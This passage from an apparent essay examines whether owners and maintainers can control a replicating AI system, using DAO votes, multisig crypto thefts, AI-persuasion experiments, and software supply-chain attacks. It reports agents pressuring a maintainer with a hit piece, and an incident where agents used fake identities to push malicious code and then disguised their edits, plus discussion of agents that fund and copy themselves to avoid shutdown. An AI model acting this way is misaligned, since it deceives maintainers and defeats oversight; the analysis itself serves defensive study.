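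These figures probably overstate participation, because anyone who voted once in the quarter counted as active, and more proposals give people more chances to vote. Tchuente also doesn't claim that workload alone explains the change, since a dispute may both cause a burst of proposals and affect turnout directly. But nine proposals a quarter is very few for an AI system. If the Darwin Gödel Machine's owners had voted on every new agent at the rate it produced them, they would have faced about 520 votes a quarter. To get a bad change past its owners, a system could submit many dull ones first.

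The effect of an owner's absence depends on the voting rule. Under a k-of-n rule, absence amounts to refusal, but when a majority of the votes cast decides, absent owners leave the decision to those who still vote. Most token votes work this way, usually with a quorum (a minimum total vote).

According to the governance guide for Botto, an AI artist, each proposal gets seven days of discussion and then a 72-hour vote, in which it needs two-thirds of the votes and a quorum of 500,000 tokens. If turnout only just meets the quorum, about 333,000 tokens can pass a proposal. The quorum counts tokens, so a few large holders could meet it without anyone else. Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein write in *Botto* that over 3,000 people evaluate the art and help manage the artist, but we can't tell from that how many vote on a typical rule change.

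An outside critique, *Botto DAO Governance and Tokenomics Relational Sustainability Brief*, argues that most participants choose pictures while a wealthy few make the economic decisions, but it gives no voting figures to support this. It also objects that Botto's image-making software runs on servers outside the blockchain, so whoever controls those servers can override the token holders. This second objection is more serious for anyone who wants to control an AI system by vote.

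Owners can deal with absence by requiring approval from a set number of named people instead of a set number of tokens, treating silence as refusal, and limiting how many requests they receive. These rules slow the group's decisions, and busy owners will be tempted to let somebody else sign for them.

### A permission that nobody cancelled

That temptation contributed to one of the largest thefts in cryptocurrency, from Ronin, a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity. Ronin's bridge is a program that holds money deposited from the Ethereum blockchain. In 2022, releasing that money required signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that check and sign transactions. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine.

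Ronin's *Back to Building* explains how the thieves got the fifth signature. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked the Axie DAO, which ran another validator, for help. The DAO allowed the company to sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022, attackers who had compromised one Sky Mavis employee reached the company's four validators and used the old permission to get the DAO's signature. They took cryptocurrency worth about $625 million, according to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*.

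The rule required five signatures, but breaking into one company, Sky Mavis, was enough to get them. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) blamed the small number of validators, and Ronin later planned to have more than 100. That explanation seems only half right, because it also matters who runs the validators. If nine separate organisations had each run one of the nine validators, the thieves would have had to break into five of them. Having a hundred validators would have helped very little if Sky Mavis still ran most of them.

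Ronin also raised the threshold to eight of nine validators, even though the company had originally chosen five because some validators kept falling behind. Any two idle validators could then block every withdrawal.

Nobody noticed the theft until six days later, when a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Owners of an AI system might not get even that complaint, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, still answering questions as usual.

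The obvious precautions are to give no organisation more than one key, make permission to sign for someone else expire automatically, and raise an alarm when someone reads the whole weights file. An attacker could still break into several organisations in turn. The Palisade agents could find and use login details on deliberately weak machines, but those experiments did not test whether an AI system could collect signing keys from several well-defended owners.

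### Signing the wrong thing

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept part of its reserves in a wallet that required at least three signatures. In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from it without needing to steal any of the signers' keys. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to the North Korean government. The FBI had also linked the Ronin theft to North Korean hackers.

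*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how attackers deceived Bybit's signers. The signers used a web page made by another company, Safe. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. Those signers saw a routine transfer on the page, but the request that reached their signing devices would give the attackers control of the wallet, and they approved it. All the signatures were genuine, and the wallet counted them correctly.

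Bybit (2025) said the attack on it "masked the signing interface". Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on their hardware devices. Rivas and colleagues show how similar the real and false requests would have looked on such a device, with long strings of characters in both. Bybit had also approved a similar request in January. An analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (2025) concludes that requiring several signatures guarantees nothing if an attacker can compromise the signers or control what they see.

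Owners who approve new versions of a model would face the same problem. Suppose five owners all use the same signing program. Each computes the hash of a package, sees the number they expect and presses "sign", but the program sends a different hash to the signing device. They have then approved a package that none of them has tested. Thieves had to break into Safe to tamper with its page, but an AI system that writes most of its developer's software might have a chance to alter the signing program during its ordinary work. None of the evidence here shows a system doing so.

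A better arrangement would give each owner a separate device that computes the hash itself and displays the request in words, such as "replace version 12 with version 13 on chip 4817 until 1 March". The owners should buy these devices from more than one supplier. Rivas and colleagues also recommend a simpler wallet that performs only the few operations its owners need, and suggest automatically checking each transaction against a fixed policy. A signing tool for AI systems could likewise offer three or four kinds of request and reject everything else.

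### Signatures saved for later

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, had a five-member Security Council with administrative powers, and two signatures were enough to use them. In an April 2026 theft, attackers took over those powers and emptied the accounts, according to *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026).

BlockSec, a security firm, found that the attackers had persuaded or tricked two members into signing the harmful instructions in advance, then kept the signatures until they were ready to use them. BlockSec published its analysis before Drift had given a full account, so it's not certain how the attackers misled the two members.

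On Solana, a transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, but the attackers used a legitimate feature that lets it remain valid. Blockaid's *$285M Gone* adds that Drift had set up a new council a few days earlier with no delay between approval and execution. (Blockaid sells a product that it says would have prevented the theft.)

ForkLog reports that the attackers also invented employment histories and professional contacts to seem trustworthy, and that some people involved met Drift's representatives in person. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, describes the case mainly as an abuse of human trust and recommends that companies treat approvals and hiring as part of their security.

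Owners of an AI system could make every signature expire quickly and require a waiting period, perhaps a week, between the last signature and the change. Any owner could cancel the approval during that period. At Drift, this would have given the other three council members a chance to ask what was going on. A waiting period suits copies and successors, which are rarely urgent, but urgent repairs would need a faster procedure. An attacker, whether human or AI, would then try to pass off a harmful change as a repair. The owners could limit the damage by allowing the faster procedure only to remove permissions or restore an earlier approved version.

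### Votes for sale

Someone who can't trick the voters may be able to buy votes instead. In April 2022, an attacker used a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single blockchain transaction, to take over Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project governed by token vote. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion in assets and converted them into voting power. An emergency rule let a two-thirds majority pass a proposal immediately once it was a day old. The attacker had submitted a proposal the day before, and now had enough votes to pass it alone, take the project's funds and repay the loan. The project lost about $182 million.

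How often people buy votes in less spectacular ways is harder to tell. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) describes research showing that some voters held tokens for only one voting period, as one would expect if they acquired them for that vote. For 14.8% of the proposals in another analysis, more tokens changed hands in the preceding 100 days than the winning side needed for a majority. This suggests that a buyer would often have found enough tokens on the market. It doesn't show that anyone bought a majority, because one token can change hands many times and most traders probably want a profit.

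Counting only the tokens that people held before anyone announced the proposal would have defeated the Beanstalk attack. Requiring voters to lock up their tokens for some months makes borrowed votes more expensive. Botto gives votes only to people who stake their tokens in its contracts. The simplest protection for an AI system would be to give the votes to named owners who can't transfer them. But those owners can still take bribes to vote a certain way, and under a three-of-five rule a briber needs to persuade only three of them.

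An AI system would need money to bribe the people who approve. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the market valued blockchain-based AI agents at $8.6 billion in December 2024. The agents could not have spent that sum on bribes, because it is what investors thought the projects were worth. But the survey also describes technical standards that give agents their own accounts and let them make payments, so a system might not need a human accomplice to move money.

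### When the system pays its owners

If owners earn more when a system spreads, it doesn't need to bribe them to approve its spread. Token holders of the AI artist Botto get a share of its sales as well as a vote, according to Botto's *Join us*. This arrangement is fairly harmless for a system that makes pictures.

Suppose a capable system earns $1 million a year, which five owners share equally, and a second copy would earn the same amount. Each owner would gain another $200,000 a year by approving the copy. If the copy has a 2% chance each year of doing $100 million of damage to other people, the expected damage is $2 million a year, twice what the copy earns. The owners still gain by approving it unless someone can make them pay for the damage.

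People with money in a system have a good reason to prevent small and visible harms, because a scandal would reduce the value of their tokens. An unpaid volunteer who approves a bad change has no such investment to lose. But an owner can't lose more than they invested, and the worst accidents could do far more damage than that to other people.

Some evidence also suggests that people with influence over votes use it for private gain. *Slaying the Dragon* cites a study in which the managers of DAO proposals earned 9.5% more than the market by trading on inside knowledge, while other voters made no significant short-term gain.

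Shared income is also a source of common-cause failure. Separate keys and different signing software don't help if all five owners want the same bonus. A group could pay its owners a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the number of copies, and reserve some of the votes for people who receive nothing from the system, such as a public regulator. The paid owners would still fear losing the fee altogether, which may make them reluctant to refuse anything that keeps the system in business.

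### Arguing the owners round

A system may not need to deceive or bribe people if it can make a good case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic. The table shows how much further each kind of human persuader moved people's ratings than that chat did.

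| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

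The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, and the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They were slightly more persuasive with coaching, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The researchers assessed 275 people individually in the first two experiments and estimated that none was more persuasive than the AI was on average.

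AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount it wrote. It answered in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade participants. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. Owners who expect to notice when a system is misleading them may not.

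In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, compared with the unrelated chat. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to an owner with a signing key. The participants stood to lose only a pound, or nothing when they changed their opinion about a policy. They were paid volunteers who spoke to strangers for a quarter of an hour, with nobody arguing the other side. Owners would have more at stake and ideally would know more. In the experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller with better-informed participants (5.4 points) than with less-informed ones (7.0 points).

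On the other hand, an owner might work with the system every day for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from someone we already know can be unusually effective. Their most worrying figure is that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. If owners were as easy to convert, a rule requiring approval from three of five owners would, 46% of the time, let through a request that all five had first opposed. Owners would almost certainly be harder to convert, because some of those participants may have moved only from just below the midpoint of the scale to just above it. But a safeguard against a capable persuader shouldn't depend on owners being harder to convert.

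Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. This fading doesn't help if the owner has already approved the request, but it supports a waiting period followed by a second vote. However, the researchers did not measure how much of the effect disappears in a week, and a system that can talk to the owners during that week could renew it.

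Owners could instead restrict how the system argues for its request. It might submit one written request of about 500 words, with no private conversations, and a person or a different system would argue against it at the same length. Limiting length and speed was the only measure that closed the gap in these experiments. The limited AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, so the opposing side would need to argue well.

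### Users who want the system kept

Pressure can also come from people who have no vote. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o, and some compared losing it to losing a friend. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests.

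GPT-4o's users pressed OpenAI to keep it because they liked talking to it, and the model didn't need a plan to survive for this to happen. A committee of owners who wanted to replace a popular system would probably face the same pressure, and some of the owners might join in. It's hard to say whether a committee would hold out better than a company. OpenAI had subscriptions to lose, which unpaid owners would not, but it also had staff to deal with angry customers.

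In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez collected online posts by people attached to a distinct personality that they believed had emerged in their chatbot. Some published prompts meant to bring out the same personality in other people's chatbots, or to restore it after a change of model.

If such a prompt works, it copies only the personality's instructions, which then run on a model that somebody else already operates. Owners who guard the weights with signatures would not be asked to approve this. Such copying falls short of full replication, since a much weaker model given the same prompt would still be much weaker. Lopez's essay relies on posts that people chose to make public, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. The posts also don't show how much of the behaviour came from the chatbot and how much from a user who would have enjoyed spreading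 the idea anyway.

To reduce this kind of pressure, owners could announce a retirement date when they first release a model and keep their individual votes secret from users. They could also exclude people who are emotionally close to the system, but they would have to rely on those people to admit it.

### One actor with many names

The number of owners means little if several of them are the same person. How much power someone gains from false identities depends on the voting rule. If votes are counted by token, a person who spreads 1,000 tokens over 100 accounts gains no votes but looks like 100 people. If each account has one vote, those 100 accounts give that person 100 votes. If k of n named owners must approve, an impostor has to get onto the list k times. This is harder than opening accounts, but the impostor could then approve anything alone.

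*New Online Communities* proposes using machine learning to find accounts that vote so similarly that one actor may be running them. This could catch a lazy impostor, but a careful one could make its accounts disagree about unimportant questions. The method could also flag honest people who vote alike because they agree.

Another approach is to check people's identities when they join. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) suggests a global register of AI agents overseen partly through DAOs. The design uses "soulbound" tokens, which the holder cannot transfer, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact such as "I am on the list" without revealing who they are. The design is conceptual, and the tokens are only as reliable as whoever checks the people receiving them.

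That check should not be a text interview. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write short, slow messages, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like than when it wrote freely. Limiting a system this way therefore makes it less persuasive but better at passing for a person. Meeting candidates face to face would rule out a system with no body, but the Drift attackers got through such meetings. A system with money could hire five people with real passports, who would all pass an identity check.

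Some owners may openly appoint an AI system to vote for them. This would solve the problem of absence, because a program can read 520 proposals a quarter and needs no time off. *New Online Communities* mentions a bot that researchers trained to make or support such decisions. Xia and colleagues reviewed 118 papers on AI agents and blockchains and found only isolated studies of AI in governance and no common account of the security risks. Five owners who all appoint the same model have the same problem as five who share one adviser, because anyone who finds an argument or hidden instruction that works on one delegate can use it on all of them.

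Owners could get much of the benefit of a delegate by letting it refuse requests but not approve them. The delegate would reject the obviously bad requests and pass the rest to its owner, who would have to sign in person. A faulty or hostile delegate could delay a good change but couldn't release a copy. The owner would still see only the requests the delegate let through, and might stop reading them after a few hundred sensible ones.

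## Can maintainers keep control of the code?

Owners might vote on a new version of a model a few times a year, but the software around the model can change many times a day. Maintainers decide on those changes, and many maintainers are volunteers looking after a small piece of software that an AI system happens to use.

### How a change reaches other people's machines

Most shared software projects keep their code in a repository and handle a change in five steps:

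1. Someone proposes a change, usually as a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add and remove.
2. A maintainer reads the change, perhaps tests it, and asks for corrections or approves it.
3. A maintainer merges it into the official code.
4. A maintainer, or an automatic process that they have set up, turns the code into a numbered release and uploads it to a registry. The largest registry is npm, which holds packages (reusable pieces of software) written in JavaScript.
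5. Other people's computers download the release, often automatically, because some program on them depends on it.

People make the decisions in steps 2 and 3, and sometimes in step 4, but often nobody makes a decision in step 5. Someone who installs a package also gets every package it depends on, directly or indirectly, so they rely on maintainers whose names they never see. The same is true of an AI agent's scaffold. If its owners sign a version that fetches other packages when it starts, their signatures don't cover what it fetches.

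Review also protects users only if the release contains the code that the maintainer reviewed. A registry generally accepts a release from anyone with the right login details, so an attacker who has them can skip the first three steps.

### How xz Utils changed hands

xz Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. The next year, several other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Many investigators think these accounts worked with Tan. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that nobody paid him for the work. Over the following months he gave Tan the power to merge changes and publish releases. In February 2024 Tan published a version with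 a backdoor, which would have let the attackers run commands on many servers that accept remote logins.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while using an unfinished version of Debian Linux. Remote logins were taking too much processing power, and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. He traced both problems to xz, as he explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). Part of the backdoor was only in the release files, so people reading the repository could not have seen it. Most of it was in the repository, but in two scrambled files among the test data, according to a reply by Patrakov (2024). Developers need strange and damaged files to test a compression tool, so nobody expected to be able to read them.

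Freund found the backdoor after it had been public for about five weeks, and he went looking only because each login took about half a second longer than it should. A faster backdoor might have reached the main stable versions of Linux, which this one had not yet done. Open-source developers often argue that when enough people can read the code, someone will find every serious bug, and access to the source did help Freund trace this one. Thousands of people could have read xz's code, but for most of its life only one overstretched volunteer was responsible for doing so.

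Trust in a maintainer can also carry over to other projects. On the day Freund published his findings, Delalande (2024) pointed out that the same person had been involved in recent patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and hoped those patches would get extra scrutiny.

### Spreading through npm

Tan took about a year and a half to gain the right to publish, but attackers who steal a maintainer's login details can publish within minutes and automate further thefts.

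In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched their computer for login details, signed in to npm as that developer, added itself to their other packages and published them. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported more than 500 compromised packages in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). GitHub, which runs npm, said in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it had removed more than 500. On the same day as CISA's alert, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore reported more than 180 in *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025). The two agencies' figures differed because they used different research.

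Later attacks were faster. On 19 May 2026 attackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages within an hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026). In August another worm, ChainDrop, hit more than 400 packages with a combined two billion installs a month, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. The install figure is the packages' normal traffic, not a count of infected machines.

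OpenNET's *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* reports that ChainDrop also wrote itself into the configuration files of AI coding tools, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, to stay on the machine. An attack on someone else's package can therefore change an agent's scaffold without any of the agent's owners or maintainers approving the change.

The attack on axios, a package with roughly 100 million downloads a week, shows how little time people have to react. In March 2026, attackers posing as the founder of a company invited its lead maintainer to a fake Slack workspace and a video meeting, and gained access to his computer. They then published two malicious versions of the package without touching its source code. A security firm detected the first infection 89 seconds after release (VentureBeat, 2026). The versions stayed available for just under three hours (UNU,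 *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*, 2026).

A second axios maintainer responded quickly but couldn't lock the attackers out, because the hijacked account had more permissions than his own. Datadog Security Labs adds that the attackers deleted warnings other people had posted. Projects could avoid the permissions problem by letting any maintainer freeze releases, even one who can't publish alone.

### More code for each reviewer

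Attackers can skip review, but AI coding tools also make review harder, because they produce changes faster than people can read them. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

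| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size, in lines changed | 35 | 61 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier total, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

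He and colleagues measured review time from the first human review to the merge. It was about 20% longer for AI-written changes than for other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This includes waiting time, so it doesn't measure how long anybody spent reading. They measured the depth of a review by whether the reviewer wrote a comment. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may follow careful reading, but it seems unlikely that reviewers read twice as many changes, many of them larger, as carefully as before.

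Meanwhile, the share of changes that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that they later reverted (undid) stayed flat. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden surge in broken code. However, He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a problem before developers revert the change, so the backdoor in xz would have counted as a successful change for the five weeks before it was discovered.

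This was one company with generous AI budgets, but open-source projects show some of the same strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories for AI research and development. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI got a review from someone other than the author. For people who run fleets of agents, that rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The gap between AI-written and other changes disappears when each contributor gets equal weight, so a few prolific users may account for much of it.

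Projects don't seem to review changes from outsiders more closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI were closed without explicit review, and that those from outsiders were approved faster than those from core members.

### Agents that press maintainers

A maintainer who does read a change may face pressure to accept it. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, closed a pull request from an AI agent. Matplotlib requires each new piece of code to have a person who can show that they understand it. According to Willison (2026), the agent ran on OpenClaw, the program whose agents can edit their own instructions, and its pull request offered a small speed improvement. After Shambaugh closed the request, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

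Shambaugh describes this in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* as an autonomous attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent's operator later came forward. 404 Media warns that people often exaggerate what such agents do alone, and that humans produced much of the supposed AI activity on Moltbook. Whether or not the agent acted alone, Shambaugh, a volunteer, had to deal with a public attack on his reputation because he had followed the project's rules.

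In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a more serious case in *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had given agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, then created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

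Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. But in some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, and AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI also says it can't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

The tactics resemble those that people apparently used against Collin, but AISI's agents tried them within four days. An agent could also approach many projects at once. If a scaffold depends on 500 packages with different maintainers, and each maintainer has an independent 1% chance of accepting a malicious change, the chance that at least one accepts is over 99%. The risk is high even if every maintainer is careful, because any one of the 500 can let a malicious change in.

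### What could help maintainers?

Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that, after the AISI case, security specialists warned against approval that depends on one person's judgement. A two-reviewer rule would have required Tan to get someone else's approval for each change to xz. But the second reviewer has to be someone the project knows, or an attacker can supply that person too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, two human reviews of every change would also raise each reviewer's load to about four times its original level, and many of the second reviews would probably be silent approvals. It makes more sense to require two reviewers only for the code that controls releases, permissions and the checking of owners' signatures.

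The axios attackers never submitted anything for review, so a second approval has to cover the release as well. Since May 2026, npm has let projects hold each release until a maintainer confirms it with an extra login check (GitHub, 2026). This stops an attacker who has stolen only the key that an automated process uses. If the attacker controls a maintainer's computer, a different maintainer would have to confirm the release.

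Users can also wait before installing a release. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) recommends waiting seven days, and GitHub's automatic update tool now waits three days by default, except for security fixes. Either delay would have been long enough to avoid the poisoned axios versions, but not for xz. Waiting helps only if somebody examines the release in the meantime. According to GitHub, npm receives over 30,000 packages a day, hundreds of them malicious, and a person confirms each suspected case.

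With reproducible builds, anyone who builds a release from the same source gets an identical file. Several people can build it separately and compare hashes, which exposes a release that differs from the reviewed code. This would have exposed the poisoned axios versions. For xz, the builders would have had to start from the repository, because building from the release files would have reproduced the backdoor. A matching hash also doesn't show that the source is harmless. ChainDrop's first malicious release had a valid certificate showing that it came from the project's own release process, which the attackers had taken over.

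Paying maintainers would address the weakness that Tan exploited. With a salary, Collin might have had time to review the code himself, or money to hire a colleague he chose. But the developers in the study by He and colleagues already had salaries, and human review still became less thorough. The money has to fund time for reading code, and even then it doesn't protect a maintainer from a convincing impostor.

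AI-assisted review is the only one of these remedies that can easily keep pace with AI-written code, and it can catch routine mistakes before a person reads the code. It becomes risky when it replaces the person. The company in He and colleagues' study had begun to let automated review approve some changes, which removes the human decision from step 2. Models often share blind spots, so an AI reviewer may miss the mistakes of the AI that wrote the code. The reviewer is also a target, since one of AISI's agents tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI tools to follow. As with an owner's AI delegate, it is safer to let the AI reviewer block changes but not approve them.

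### Why review works less well for weights

Reading billions of altered weights would not help a reviewer, even one with enough time, because no single weight has a meaning they could check. The attackers hid most of the xz backdoor in binary files, the one kind that reviewers didn't expect to understand, and all of a model's weights are stored in binary files.

Reviewers can read the training code and sample the training data, but they also need to know that the weights came from that code and data. Repeating a large training run to check would be extremely expensive, and the new weights might not match the originals. Chips can add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding slightly, and even a tiny difference in the weights changes their hash.

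That leaves tests of how the model behaves, which can show that it is worse at something but are poor at finding behaviour hidden behind a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every billion prompts, a million random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Slow logins led to the discovery of the xz backdoor, but changing a model's weights need not slow it down, because it does the same number of calculations whatever their values.

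Maintainers can still review the code that controls what the model may do. If a separate program holds the login details and copies files or starts a training run only with the owners' signatures, a reviewer can check that program line by line, even though nobody can check the model that sends it requests in this way.

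## Can many owners stop a system that is already running?

Owners can refuse a new copy by doing nothing, because a k-of-n rule counts a missing signature as a no. Stopping an existing copy takes more work, because somebody has to switch off the machine, cut off its money or let its permission expire. If ten copies are running, the owners have to do this ten times, and any copy they miss may be able to make more.

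Under the expiring licences that Petrie and Aarne propose, a chip would stop by itself if it got no new licence, so stopping a system would only require refusing to renew. On ordinary machines, a system keeps running for as long as the hosts leave it on.

### The No-Off Problem

When one company runs a model, a few people can order its data centre to cut the power. Alexander Long of Pluralis Research considers a model that many paid hosts train and run together over the internet. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), he argues that such a model keeps working as long as enough hosts stay online to hold it. He named this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of the kind of network he wants to build, though he thinks such networks would reduce the risks of AI overall.

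Suppose a system has 1,000 hosts and any 50 of them can run it. A campaign persuades each host to leave with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average, 100 hosts stay, twice as many as the system needs.

| Chance that each host leaves | Hosts left, on average | Chance that the system stops |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | About 3 in a billion |
| 94% | 60 | 8% |
| 95% | 50 | 48% |
| 96% | 40 | 93% |
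| 97% | 30 | Over 99.9% |

The campaign probably fails unless more than about 95% of the hosts leave, because any 50 of the 1,000 hosts can keep the system running even if the other 950 want it stopped. Under Buterin's weekly signatures, by contrast, the machines would stop if any one of the three signers refused.

Independence between owners makes a group safer at approving requests because one event can't affect several owners at once, but such an event may be the group's best chance of stopping a system that is already running. If 970 of the 1,000 hosts rent their machines from the same company, one court order to that company could do what the campaign couldn't.

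The example assumes that any 50 hosts will do, but a model divided into stages needs at least one host for each stage. Suppose the model has 50 stages with 20 hosts each, and 90% of the hosts leave in a single night. Each stage then has a 12% chance of losing all 20 of its hosts, and there is a 99.8% chance that at least one stage does. The remaining hosts would have to find a backup of that stage or retrain it. If the same hosts leave over a month instead, the network can copy each endangered stage to another machine before its last host goes. A sudden departure is therefore much more effective than a gradual one, but also much harder to organise.

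Hosts who leave can come back, and new hosts can replace them. Suppose 100 hosts remain after the campaign, and each week 10% of them leave while 20 new ones join. The number rises to 110 after one week and 119 after two, and eventually levels off at 200. To hold it below 50, the campaigners would need more than 40% of the hosts to leave every week for as long as new ones keep joining at that rate.

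New hosts may well keep joining, because hosts earn money from the system. If it earns $100,000 a week and divides this equally among 1,000 hosts, each gets $100. If 900 of them leave and the system's income falls by half, the remaining 100 get $500 each. Each departure can therefore make staying or joining more tempting. Long adds that a model good at influencing people could recruit more hosts itself.

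### Spoiling a training run

Long suggests an emergency remedy for a model still in training. The hosts in such a network compute gradients, which are proposed corrections to the weights, and the network combines them. Opponents of the model could join repeatedly and send in false gradients until training failed.

This sabotage works only if the network checks its hosts' work imperfectly. In one design, the network recalculates a sample of the gradients, and a host that sent a wrong one loses its deposit. Suppose the deposit is $1,000 and the network checks one gradient in 20. A false gradient then costs the saboteur $50 on average, so sending 10,000 of them costs about $500,000. Nobody would do this to make money, but a government that thought the model dangerous could easily afford it.

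If the network could check every gradient with little computation, it would reject all 10,000, and the saboteur would lose $10 million without affecting the model. The owners have good reason to want such checks, which also catch hosts who collect payment without doing the work. But installing them would remove sabotage as an emergency remedy. When Long wrote, nobody had an effective way to prove that a host had done its share of training for the largest models, partly because identical calculations can give slightly different results on different runs.

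The remedy has other weaknesses. It can't stop a finished model from answering, and the hosts might restore a version saved before the attack. It also gives anyone with $500,000 a way to ruin a training run that every owner supports. Long thinks that if the network's checks are nearly perfect, the only option left may be physical, such as disrupting the communication lines.

### Agents that pay for their own hosting

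In Long's network, people decide whether to keep hosting the model. An agent with its own money could rent machines from companies that don't know or care what it is. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, use that title for a system that gets and spends the resources it needs to keep itself running, without continuing human help. They describe four levels of independence:

1. A person pays for the agent's machines and accounts, and can end it by closing them.
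2. The agent earns enough to cover its own costs, but it depends on one hosting provider, which can shut it down.
3. The agent rents further machines and starts copies of itself there, so it can survive the loss of any one of them.
4. The agent also changes its own methods and code when a platform blocks it or a source of income dries up.

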